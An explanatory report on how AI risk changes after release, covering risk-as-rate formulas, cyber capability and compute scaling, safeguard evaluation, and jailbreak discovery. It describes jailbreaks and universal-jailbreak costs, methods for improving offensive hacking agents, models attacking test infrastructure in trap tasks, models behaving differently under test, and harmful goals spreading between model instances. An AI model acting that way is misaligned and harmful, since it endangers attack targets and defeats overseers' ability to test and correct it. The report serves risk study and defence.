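# One-off risk assessments and forecasts over time: how the risk from an AI system changes after release

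## What an AI risk assessment measures, and for how long

An AI risk assessment estimates how much harm an AI system could cause and how likely that harm is. Safety standards express the level of risk as a combination of the two (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, carry out assessments before they release a new model. Government institutes and independent firms also carry out assessments. The harms assessed are mostly severe: attacks on computer networks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and damaging actions that a system takes without being asked.

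A likelihood must refer to a period of time, because a 1% chance of a serious attack this week is a much greater risk than a 1% chance this century. Yet most published assessments are snapshot assessments, which report results for one version of a system at one date. A time-resolved forecast estimates how the risk will change over a stated future period and how uncertain that estimate is. The two can differ because conditions change after release. Attackers learn, developers repair protections, more people gain access, and outsiders find better tools and prompts for a model that has not changed.

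### Threat models, capabilities, safeguards and uplift

An assessment of misuse usually starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. Ziosi and colleagues give a simple example in which criminal groups with moderate resources target small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, using AI to collect e-mail addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. Assessors use the threat model to decide what is worth testing. If a system wrote flawless messages but poor code, it would help these groups deceive their targets, but they would still have to do the programming themselves.

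A capability evaluation tests what the system can do. Testers usually remove the safeguards first, to find the most it can do. A safeguard evaluation measures how much effort it takes to get harmful help with the safeguards in place. These include the model's trained refusals, classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for signs of abuse) and restrictions on who gets an account. Red teams, whose job is to find failures in the safeguards, do much of this testing. Developers worry most about them finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable way past the safeguards that works for most harmful requests in a domain.

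*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans when to test them again, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan together are enough. Retesting is needed because safeguards that work at release may fail later, for example when new jailbreaks appear.

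Uplift is the increase in risk or success that an AI system adds to what an actor could do without it. The same British body, then still called the AI Safety Institute, described its human uplift evaluations as comparisons with existing tools such as internet search. A model that recites a well-known textbook can score highly on a capability test but provide almost no uplift. The comparison is getting harder to make. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that data on attacks without AI will become scarce as attackers work AI into their ordinary operations, and that trials with recruited participants may be the only way to get a baseline.

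### From test results to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) shows how a developer can use these pieces to make a decision. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. These details may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming. Among other developers, Ziosi and colleagues found that some stop a release when a model reaches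 a threshold, while others use a series of thresholds that each require stricter protection.

OpenAI assessed both the cyber capabilities and the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have appeared in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system, where Astra found unknown flaws and chained them into attacks. In a set of jailbreak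 tests of its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company judged the remaining risk acceptable with restrictions, limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and released the model on 3 September.

The published case has a lot of information about what Astra can do and how often it refuses, but no estimate of how many people will try to misuse the model or how much a successful attack would harm its victims.

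### Risk as a rate

To see where such results fit, let a(t) be the rate of attempts, meaning how many times a year somebody tries to cause the harm in question. Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d(t) the damage that a success does. Then

risk(t) = a(t) × p(t) × d(t)

which is the expected damage per year under the conditions at time t. The product of attempts and success, h(t) = a(t) × p(t), is the hazard rate: the chance of a harmful event per unit of time, given the conditions at that time. Jackson and colleagues describe a leading method that makes the same split, and a cyber version of it that further divides attempts into the number of attackers and the attacks that each one launches.

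A capability score mainly informs p(t), and only part of it, because the score indicates what the model can contribute to an attempt. How much of that contribution reaches the attacker depends on the safeguards, and whether the attempt succeeds depends on the attacker's skill and the target's defences. Jackson and colleagues accordingly call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Capabilities can also affect the other factors indirectly, since a more capable model may attract more attackers or make a worse kind of attack possible. When factors are linked in this way, multiplying their averages can give the wrong result. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, one with 10 attempts a year at a 1% chance of success and one with 30 attempts at 3%. The expected number of successes is 0.5 a year, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success gives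 0.4. Most current risk models still treat their parameters as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues think the evidence rarely justifies.

Safeguard scores, such as refusal rates, also can't be used directly as p(t). OpenAI's 91.5% is a share of test requests, and a real attacker can send many requests. If each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of twenty did. The true figure may be much lower, because real requests are not independent and Astra has classifiers and account reviews in addition to refusals.

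The rate of attempts deserves more attention than it gets, because a failure that is negligible over a few attempts can happen regularly over many. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a kind of prompt so rare that a test set of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of the same system with ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred.

The formula also works for misaligned behaviour, where the system itself initiates the harmful action. The "attempts" are then the occasions on which the system oversteps its authority, so tests of its propensities do help estimate a(t). In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI set traps in very hard security tasks to find out whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.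 Converting these results into a yearly rate would also require knowing how many such tasks users will give the model.

### The same score, a different year

In an invented example, two systems have the same test scores and the same hazard rate, 1% a year, on release day. That rate could come from 20 serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding. System A's rate stays constant, while System B's doubles every three months, so that after t years it is 0.01 × 2^(4t) per year.

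For System A the expected number of harmful events in the first year is 0.01. For System B one has to add up the changing rate over the year:

∫₀¹ 0.01 × 2^(4t) dt = 0.01 × (2⁴ − 1) / (4 ln 2) = 0.01 × 15 / (4 ln 2) ≈ 0.054

| Time since release | Rate, System A | Rate, System B | Expected events so far, A | Expected events so far, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release day | 1% a year | 1% a year | 0 | 0 |
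| 3 months | 1% | 2% | 0.0025 | 0.0036 |
| 6 months | 1% | 4% | 0.0050 | 0.0108 |
| 9 months | 1% | 8% | 0.0075 | 0.0252 |
| 12 months | 1% | 16% | 0.0100 | 0.0541 |

System B is more than five times as dangerous over the year, and more than half of its expected events fall in the last three months. This could happen without any change in the model's capabilities. Attempts could have grown from 20 to 320 a year while the chance of success per attempt stayed at 1 in 2,000. Or attempts could have stayed at 20 a year while the chance of success rose from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 125 because attackers had found a gap in the safeguards. In either case, a capability test repeated at the end of the year could give the same score as on release day.

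The year's total risk depends heavily on what the developer does after release. If it notices the rise at six months, immediately brings the rate back to 1% and holds it there, the total is about 0.016. A developer's response time is how long it needs to notice a rise in risk and bring it back down, and no test of the model on release day measures this.

A snapshot, if it covers all three factors, gives risk(t) for one date. A forecast has to give a distribution over a period, since nobody knows on release day which path the system will follow. Somebody who thought A and B equally likely would expect 0.032 events in the first year, but that figure describes neither system, so the forecast should show both paths. Forecasters should also state how long the forecast is valid. Extended to a second year, System B's curve gives 0.92 expected events, but few people would believe that the doubling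 continues uninterrupted for that long. This is one reason some people prefer frequent snapshots to forecasts.

### Error, omission and expiry

People often object that an assessment "missed" a risk, which may mean one of three things. The assessment may have been wrong when it was written. It may have measured one part of the risk correctly but left out the rest. Or it may have been correct and complete when it was written but later gone out of date. Only the third problem is caused by the passage of time, and a forecast does not fix the other two.

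Risk assessments are often wrong about how dangerous a system is on the day of the test. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than it will have in real use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that participants in human studies spend the first part of a trial learning an unfamiliar environment, so a short trial can underestimate real adversaries, who have time to learn. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Scarce tools and short trials make a system look less dangerous than it is, while test questions that leaked into the training data make it look more dangerous, which is why OpenAI built its second exploit set. A better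 test on the same day would fix each of these errors.

The clearest example of omission comes from *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, February 2025). The researchers wrote 100 neutrally phrased requests, each about one technical step, that an attacker might put to a chat assistant during a day's work. They sent them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests, and accuracy was 55% for Claude, 52% for GPT-4 and 33% for Gemini. When the researchers stated the malicious purpose, compliance fell to between 64% and 81%. On a standard set of blunt requests for help with hacking, the models complied with at most 34%.

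Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that the use gave cause for only moderate concern, although nine in ten requests granted and half the answers right would sound alarming as a risk assessment. They considered two questions the test had left out, whether attackers would adopt this kind of help and whether it would make attacks worse. The help made attackers somewhat faster, but it neither cut their costs much nor let them attack many more targets at once. It sped up techniques that already existed and was of little use to people without technical knowledge. They pointed to phishing as a precedent. Writing the e-mails had probably not been what held the criminals back, since the FBI saw no notable rise in reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, while a separate count fell suddenly when a provider of free web domains shut down.

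The conclusion is less well supported than the measurements. The judgements about adoption and impact are qualitative, with no figures for how many attackers would use such help, and the grading relied partly on matching strings of text. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that phishing might have stayed flat because criminals adopt tools gradually, in which case the flat trend reflected only an early stage of adoption. These limitations don't undermine the main point that the same scores are compatible with very different levels of risk. Leaving out adoption and impact can also hide danger, for instance when a system with a modest score is used in a very large number of attempts.

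The verdict of "moderate" was correct for the models tested, but it is now out of date as a guide to AI in cyberattacks generally. It concerned question-and-answer help from 2024 models, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that near-future capabilities could change it. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers and said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Those are new attacks at scale, a combination that was absent in February 2025.

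Current practice doesn't consistently account for risk assessments going out of date. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for a safety margin, which is the distance between the measured result and the level of risk they judge unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues report that this margin has to cover weak testing and later changes, such as capability improvements or ways around the safeguards, and that developers' thresholds often include no margin at all. A fixed margin also runs out. For System B, a fourfold margin lasts six months, or less if testing error has already used up part of it.

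*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that an auditor's assurance should stay valid only while its assumptions hold, with automatic downgrades after material changes or a fixed expiry date. Developers' current practice falls short of this. Google DeepMind, for example, commits to updating its risk domains and capability levels at least once a year, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no description of how a new risk discovered in monitoring would lead to fresh threat modelling. Ziosi and colleagues note that some proposals for safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough in a stated setting) go further and ask the developer to show that the chance of a catastrophe stays below a limit throughout a deployment window. Tests from a single date cannot show this without some assumption about what happens afterwards.

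It can be hard to tell whether a risk assessment was wrong from the start or has become outdated. Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak two months after release. The gap in the safeguards was there on the first day, so if the assessors concluded that there were no such gaps, they were wrong from the start. If they reported only how much effort their red team had spent without finding one, their assessment was accurate, but it became outdated when the method was published and jailbreaking the system took almost no effort.

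## How a system's capabilities and behaviour change after release

Outsiders can often get a released model to do more than its developer did in testing. They can give it more computing power, write better software around it or, if they have its parameters, train it further. The developer may also update the model or let it remember earlier work. Such changes mostly affect p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds, in the formula risk(t) = a(t) × p(t) × d(t). They can raise p(t) even if nobody finds a new way past the safeguards.

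Wei, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton University, Microsoft and the University of California, Irvine, measured how much an attacker could gain in this way (*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, 2025). They worked with an agent, which combines a language model with a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands, see the results and decide what to do next.

### An attacker who improves the agent

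In the study's threat model, the attacker can change both the model and the scaffold but has limited computing power. The attacker gets no help from experts, reference material or a stronger model, and has to improve the agent using only the agent's own successes and failures. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help so that they could attribute any gain to the model itself. This also makes their estimates conservative, since a real attacker could give the agent a web browser, or read its failed attempts and correct it by hand.

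Hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because success is usually obvious. Attackers can tell whether they got into a system or whether a decrypted message is readable. Researchers call such a check a verifier, and an attacker who has one can try many approaches and keep those that work. The same methods would probably help less with harmful tasks where feedback is slow or ambiguous, such as making a biological weapon.

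Trying again is not always possible, though. Someone analysing a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, but someone guessing passwords on a login page may be locked out after a few failures. Wei and colleagues call the first kind of task non-stateful and the second stateful. The number of targets also matters, because an attacker locked out of one firm can try the same attack on another that uses the same software.

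The study tested five ways to improve an agent. Three use computing power during the attack, and two use it beforehand on practice tasks. The budget was 8 hours on an H100, a widely used AI processor.

| Change to the agent | When the attacker spends the computing power | Possible with only one attempt? | What the study's budget covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | During the attack | No | Up to 33 attempts |
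| More rounds of commands per attempt | During the attack | Yes | Gains stopped at 40 rounds, after 2.5 hours |
| Revising the prompt after each failure | During the attack | No | Up to 15 revisions |
| Training the model on its own successes | Before the attack | Yes | One cycle, 7.1 hours |
| Revising the agent's workflow | Before the attack | Yes | About 3 revisions, 2 hours each |

### Measuring repeated attempts

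Researchers usually report the effect of retries as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a task. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so pass@10 is about 65%.

In practice nobody knows the true chance for each task, so researchers estimate it. They run the agent k₀ times on a task, count the c runs that succeed, and compute

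pass@k = 1 − C(k₀ − c, k) / C(k₀, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k runs that contain only failures. With 12 runs (the study's default) and 3 successes, pass@1 is 25% and pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or 84%. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

This average doesn't show how much retries would help. A pass@1 of 10% could mean that the agent has a 10% chance on every task, in which case ten independent attempts would raise the score to 65%. It could also mean that the agent always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, in which case retries would add nothing. Real agents fall somewhere in between. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026), 30 agents, all built on Anthropic's Claude models, tried to repair faults in real software. In every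 round, there was at least one task, out of 55, that none of the agents solved.

Wei and colleagues describe the growth of pass@k with the curve exp(a k^(−b)). They write that a and b are both typically negative, which appears to be a slip, because the curve would then fall towards zero as attempts increased. It rises towards 1 only when a is negative and b is positive. The study's counts of failed tasks are consistent with this correction. The agent solved 58% of the test tasks in one attempt and 81% in ten, which gives a ≈ −0.54 and b ≈ 0.40. With these values, the curve predicts 75% for five attempts, which matches the measured figure. The first four retries added 17 percentage points, and the next five added only 5.

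The formula fits well within this range but is risky to extrapolate. A curve that approaches 1 implies that the agent will solve every task if it tries enough times, which isn't true of tasks beyond the model's ability.

### What $36 bought

The study used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The main tests came from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 "capture the flag" puzzles from a competition for high-school students. In each puzzle, the player has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness. Wei and colleagues dropped 10 puzzles that the agent had no way to solve, for example because a server no longer existed. They used 54 of the rest for practice and kept 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each group.

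With one attempt and up to 20 rounds of commands, the agent solved 58% of the 36 test tasks, or about 21. The best of the five methods raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, or about 29 tasks. It did so within the budget of 8 GPU hours, which cost less than $36.

Most of that gain, which was measured against a single attempt, came from being allowed to try again. Revising the prompt after each failure did best, and Wei and colleagues conclude that it has the highest risk potential of the five methods. But after ten tries it left an average of 6.7 tasks unsolved, compared with 7.0 for plain repetition.

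The evidence is weaker for the methods that work without retries. Revising the workflow reduced failed tasks per run from 16.2 to about 13. Wei and colleagues report that the agent did better on the test tasks after training on 33 of its own successful runs. However, their breakdown of failures shows 16.8 failed tasks per run after that training, slightly more than before. An attacker with only one chance would therefore have gained much less from the $36 than the headline figure suggests.

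The agent still did poorly on harder puzzles. In a typical run with 20 rounds, it solved about 3 of the 40 tasks in Cybench, which draws on professional-level competitions, and about 6 of the 200 in a set from New York University's annual contest. Allowing 30 rounds hardly changed either figure. Repeated attempts raised these very low scores.

Anyone with $36 could have achieved all these gains on the day Qwen's developers released the model, so an assessor who reported 58% as the limit of the agent's capability would have been wrong from the start. The "dynamic" in the paper's title refers to the attacker's choices at a given budget. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei pictures these choices as a bubble around the model, with a size that depends on what the attacker can afford and change. He suggests that the bubble's size may matter in American negligence cases, where liability depends partly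 on whether a harm was foreseeable. A cheap and simple modification is easier to foresee than an expensive one.

### Larger budgets and stronger models

Qwen2.5 was far behind the best models of 2026, so it wasn't obvious that the results would carry over to them. Weak agents often get stuck repeating the same command, and a fresh attempt helps them escape. A stronger model might already succeed at its first attempt, or it might make better use of extra computing power.

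Experiments on newer models mostly support the second possibility. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that AISI ran with Irregular, another evaluator of AI systems, on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed each attempt up to 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads or writes. Recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical test settings allow. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

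Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern in simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system, with no plateau in the range tested.

The token budget also changes how difficult a task a model appears able to do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures difficulty with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 to 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the most demanding tasks first. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished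 it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks and added AISI's cyber results for ten models. All ten were still improving on the hacking puzzles at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised scores by about 12 percentage points, although the sample had only 12 problems. On a medical benchmark and two software benchmarks, going beyond the usual budget raised scores by at most 1.3 points. So extra computing power doesn't reliably increase every capability, and a safety margin based on hacking results may be wrong for medicine or biology.

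McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones, using the same total budget. Ten attempts did better on average, but the advantage was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The comparison did not include the cyber data. If the same pattern holds for hacking, the fact that some hacking tasks can't be retried will protect defenders less than the Princeton results imply, because newer models can use more computing power within a single attempt.

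Even so, a long attempt in a test may be easier than the same attempt against a live target. In AISI's cyber tests, the model learned whether it had completed the task and could carry on if it had not. A real network may have staff who notice the first mistake and shut the attacker out. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents in more realistic networks and reports that their results varied a lot between runs and that the agents left warning signals for defenders. A study from the research organisation RAND, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), concludes that realistic assessments probably need active defenders, even though including them makes an assessment more complex and expensive to set up.

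### From a compute curve to a forecast

A compute curve shows how success depends on the amount of computing power spent. To turn it into a forecast, one also needs to know how much attackers will spend per attempt, C(t), and how the curve itself will shift as they find better tools and prompts. Writing S_t for the curve that applies at time t,

p(t) = S_t(C(t))

The experiments above measure S_t at one date. Attackers' future spending depends on their budgets, token prices and the number of targets they have in mind.

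Falling prices provide the most direct link to time, and AISI notes that they will make large budgets more accessible. Suppose that success rises by g percentage points with each doubling of the budget, and that the computing power a fixed sum buys doubles every m months. As long as both trends hold, success after t months is

p(t) = p(0) + g × t/m

In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so g, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 percentage points. If prices halved every six months (an invented figure), an attacker who could afford only 2 million tokens today would reach 30% on the same budget in about 28 months.

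However, few attackers would have to wait. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so someone with a particular target could pay for the full budget immediately. Price matters more to someone attacking many targets. If costs are proportional to tokens, $10,000 buys 1,000 long runs or 25,000 short ones. At the success rates in AISI's illustration, the long runs would succeed 300 times and the short ones 1,250 times. An attacker who doesn't care who the victims are would choose short runs and attack more targets when prices fell. That raises the rate of attempts, a(t), without changing the success rate measured in the test.

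On their hard tasks, however, AISI and Irregular found that the average cost per success fell at first as the budget grew, because short runs hardly ever succeeded. It rose again once extra tokens were mostly prolonging hopeless runs. Forecasters therefore need to know both which targets attackers will choose and how much computing power those attackers can afford.

Cheaper computing power could also help defenders, but perhaps not as much as attackers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that larger budgets raised agents' success on Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark of defensive work. The defensive agents often spent the extra money on more searches after overlooking the crucial evidence. One comparison doesn't establish a general advantage for attackers, but forecasters would need some evidence to assume that both sides gain equally from cheaper tokens.

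### Better software around the same model

The curve S_t shifts when somebody improves the scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that current safety frameworks may overlook a rewritten scaffold around an unchanged model, because they schedule new assessments around model training. In their view, fixed parameters eventually limit what an agent can do, but the agent may keep improving for a long time before it reaches that limit. In one of their examples, an agent writes a script to run tests in isolation and later reuses it to make repairs that it previously had no way to check.

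They present this as a hypothesis and propose an experiment, which they have not run, where researchers keep the model fixed and add parts of the scaffold one at a time. A version of that experiment spread over time would be especially useful for forecasting. Assessors could test one frozen model every few months with the best public tools then available, and measure how quickly S_t rises while the model stays the same.

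Future gains may be smaller because outsiders may have less to add. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that developers now train models to do much of what scaffolds used to do, such as choosing what to try next, recovering from errors and recognising when a result is good enough. The evidence is only suggestive and comes from a few model families, so assessors can't yet assume that a new model has little room for improvement after release.

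Developers know that models can improve after training, but they don't always account for this in a way others can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company partial credit for promising to account for such improvements. The reviewers wanted to know how large a margin the company was adding, and whether it had allowed for models that perform better with more computing power at the time of use.

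### Updates, memory and continual learning

Developers can also change the model itself after release. They usually collect feedback, train a new version, test it and then release it. Between updates, the model's parameters stay fixed, even as users talk to it.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) says that an evaluation of a model with fixed parameters remains valid until the next update. But the evaluation can become outdated sooner, because larger budgets and better scaffolds can add a lot to what a frozen model can do. Fixed parameters still give assessors a definite version to retest, provided they know when the developer has replaced it. The post acknowledges that companies reveal little about how often they update their models.

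Memory can change how an assistant behaves without changing the model's parameters. The assistant may save notes about a user or look up documents from earlier work, which changes the text that the model reads. If a stored document causes harm, the developer can delete it. But a model with six months of notes may behave differently than it did when assessors tested it with an empty memory, and assessors can't test every set of notes that users will create.

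With continual learning, the parameters themselves change during use. A coding assistant could learn about new software libraries and a team's habits instead of repeating the same mistakes. But neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new, and this could affect a model's trained refusals because they are stored in the same parameters. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how an imaginary assistant, CodeBot, could change unintentionally. It might pick up hacking techniques from legitimate conversations with security researchers. It might also come to refuse less often, because users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason and are happier when it then complies.

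A small drift of this kind could be hard to notice in a test score but still raise the risk substantially. If a model's refusal rate fell from 99% to 98%, the share of harmful requests that got through would double. The hazard rate would also double if the number of attempts stayed the same and there were no other safeguards.

If developers kept testing a model that learns from every conversation, it would also learn from the tests and might get better at passing them without becoming safer. Developers could avoid this by testing a separate copy and discarding it afterwards, although the results would apply only to the model as it was when they copied it. The Oxford post also proposes limits on how far a model may drift before it needs a new evaluation, logs of what it has learned, and designs that keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. A drift limit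 would need a good measure of change, since a model could change very little on average but a lot on the rare requests that matter.

This is still a warning about a future kind of system. The post relies on CodeBot and gives no measurements from a deployed model. According to the post, continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models by January 2026, and its author thought this was still some way off.

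### Misaligned behaviour that arises or spreads in use

A model might also start pursuing harmful goals during deployment, even if its parameters never change and it behaved well in every test. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this is the most plausible way for a near-future model to become consistently hostile to its developer's intentions.

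A company runs many copies, or instances, of a model at once, and its tests only partly resemble the tasks they work on. An instance working on an unusually ambitious project might adopt a harmful goal that never appeared in testing, because the tests offered no comparable opportunity. It could then influence other instances through something they all read, such as a shared codebase, a memory file or a public website. A more capable instance might do this deliberately, for example by getting into the company's servers and altering the instructions that other instances receive. Ambitious, long-term goals would be especially likely to spread, because an instance with such a goal benefits from recruiting others.

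Redwood Research points out that a harmful goal which first appears during deployment has no tests to get through, so it could become a danger in less capable models than deceptive alignment could. In deceptive alignment, which is the more familiar worry, a model has harmful goals from training onwards and has to conceal them through nearly all of its training and testing.

There has been one mild example of odd behaviour spreading between instances of an AI system. For a time Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, and Redwood Research attributes this to a trait that spread through material on the internet. The case shows that such behaviour can spread without any planning, but it is much weaker evidence about hidden, strategic behaviour, because anyone reading X could see what was happening.

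The danger depends on how readily the behaviour spreads. Suppose each affected instance affects r others on average. If r stays below 1, one initial case leads to 1/(1 − r) cases in total, including itself, which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the number can keep growing until someone intervenes or no instances are left to affect. Tests of single instances before release can at best estimate how often the first case occurs. They can't estimate r, because it depends on how the company connects its instances and how quickly it notices a problem. Redwood Research doesn't estimate r either.

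Redwood Research considers the serious version quite unlikely in current models because they are too unreliable and too poor at long-term planning and concealment. Anthropic gives much the same reasons in its risk report on Claude Mythos. That was the only company report Redwood Research found that explicitly discusses this kind of spread in a particular deployment. The corresponding documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Muse Spark did not discuss it.

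The reasoning will no longer hold if models become better at planning and concealment. The absence of such spread in earlier deployments would then be weaker evidence, because those deployments would have involved less capable models. A developer could argue that the first attempts would probably be clumsy enough to detect, but Redwood Research doubts this because a model with a harmful goal might act on it only when it had a good chance of success.

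Redwood Research agrees with most of Anthropic's analysis but criticises the company for leaving it out of the same report's overall risk assessment. It wants Anthropic to treat the spread of misalignment as a separate risk and to consider whether the model's motivations will remain stable throughout the deployment, instead of assuming they will.

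## How attackers find gaps in safeguards and developers repair them

Before release, only the developer's staff and the testers it invites look for gaps in a model's safeguards. After release, anyone with an account can look for as long as the model stays available, and a person who finds a way around the safeguards can post it for others to copy.

The number of gaps that outsiders find each month, λ(t), depends on how hard they search and how hard the gaps are to find:

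λ(t) = E(t) / c(t)

Here E(t) is the effort outsiders put into searching each month, and c(t) is the average effort needed for one discovery. A safeguard evaluation before release can estimate c but can't measure E, which may rise many times over on release day. After release, c may fall as people share partial successes, or rise as the developer closes the gaps that are easy to find.

### GPT-5's first day

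OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. A company spokesperson said staff and outside testers had spent about 5,000 hours in total red teaming the model, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. At least three groups, including the security firms NeuralTrust and Tenable, claimed to have bypassed its safeguards within a day of the release.

Five thousand hours is a lot of work for a company, but 100,000 users could match it by spending three minutes each. Most users have no special skill, so their hours would be less productive than a professional's. But the security firms NeuralTrust and Tenable succeeded quickly without a crowd by using or adapting existing methods, which mainly shows how well old methods carried over to a new model.

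Both firms obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail, a crude petrol bomb that people made long before AI. The safeguards clearly failed, but the answers would have given an attacker very little uplift. SC Media's account includes no example of help with a biological weapon. A third firm, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and, on its own scale, scored GPT-5 at 2.4% for security without added safety instructions and 43.4% with a basic set. The result therefore depends heavily on how a customer sets up the model. All three firms sell security products or services, so they had a commercial reason to publicise a quick success.

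A model can go through long red teaming and still be bypassed quickly if its developer protects some subjects much better than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the AI Security Institute, Davies describes a model whose safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. OpenAI's total of 5,000 hours of red teaming doesn't show how the testers divided their time between subjects, so it is a poor guide to how well GPT-5 would resist any particular kind of misuse.

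### What a first failure costs

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares safeguards in dollars. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. They tried these attacks on leading models with harmful requests in five domains. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it produced specific, relevant answers to at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain.

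The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. The expert's attacks included another 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set included one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for those two models would cost more than $14,200.

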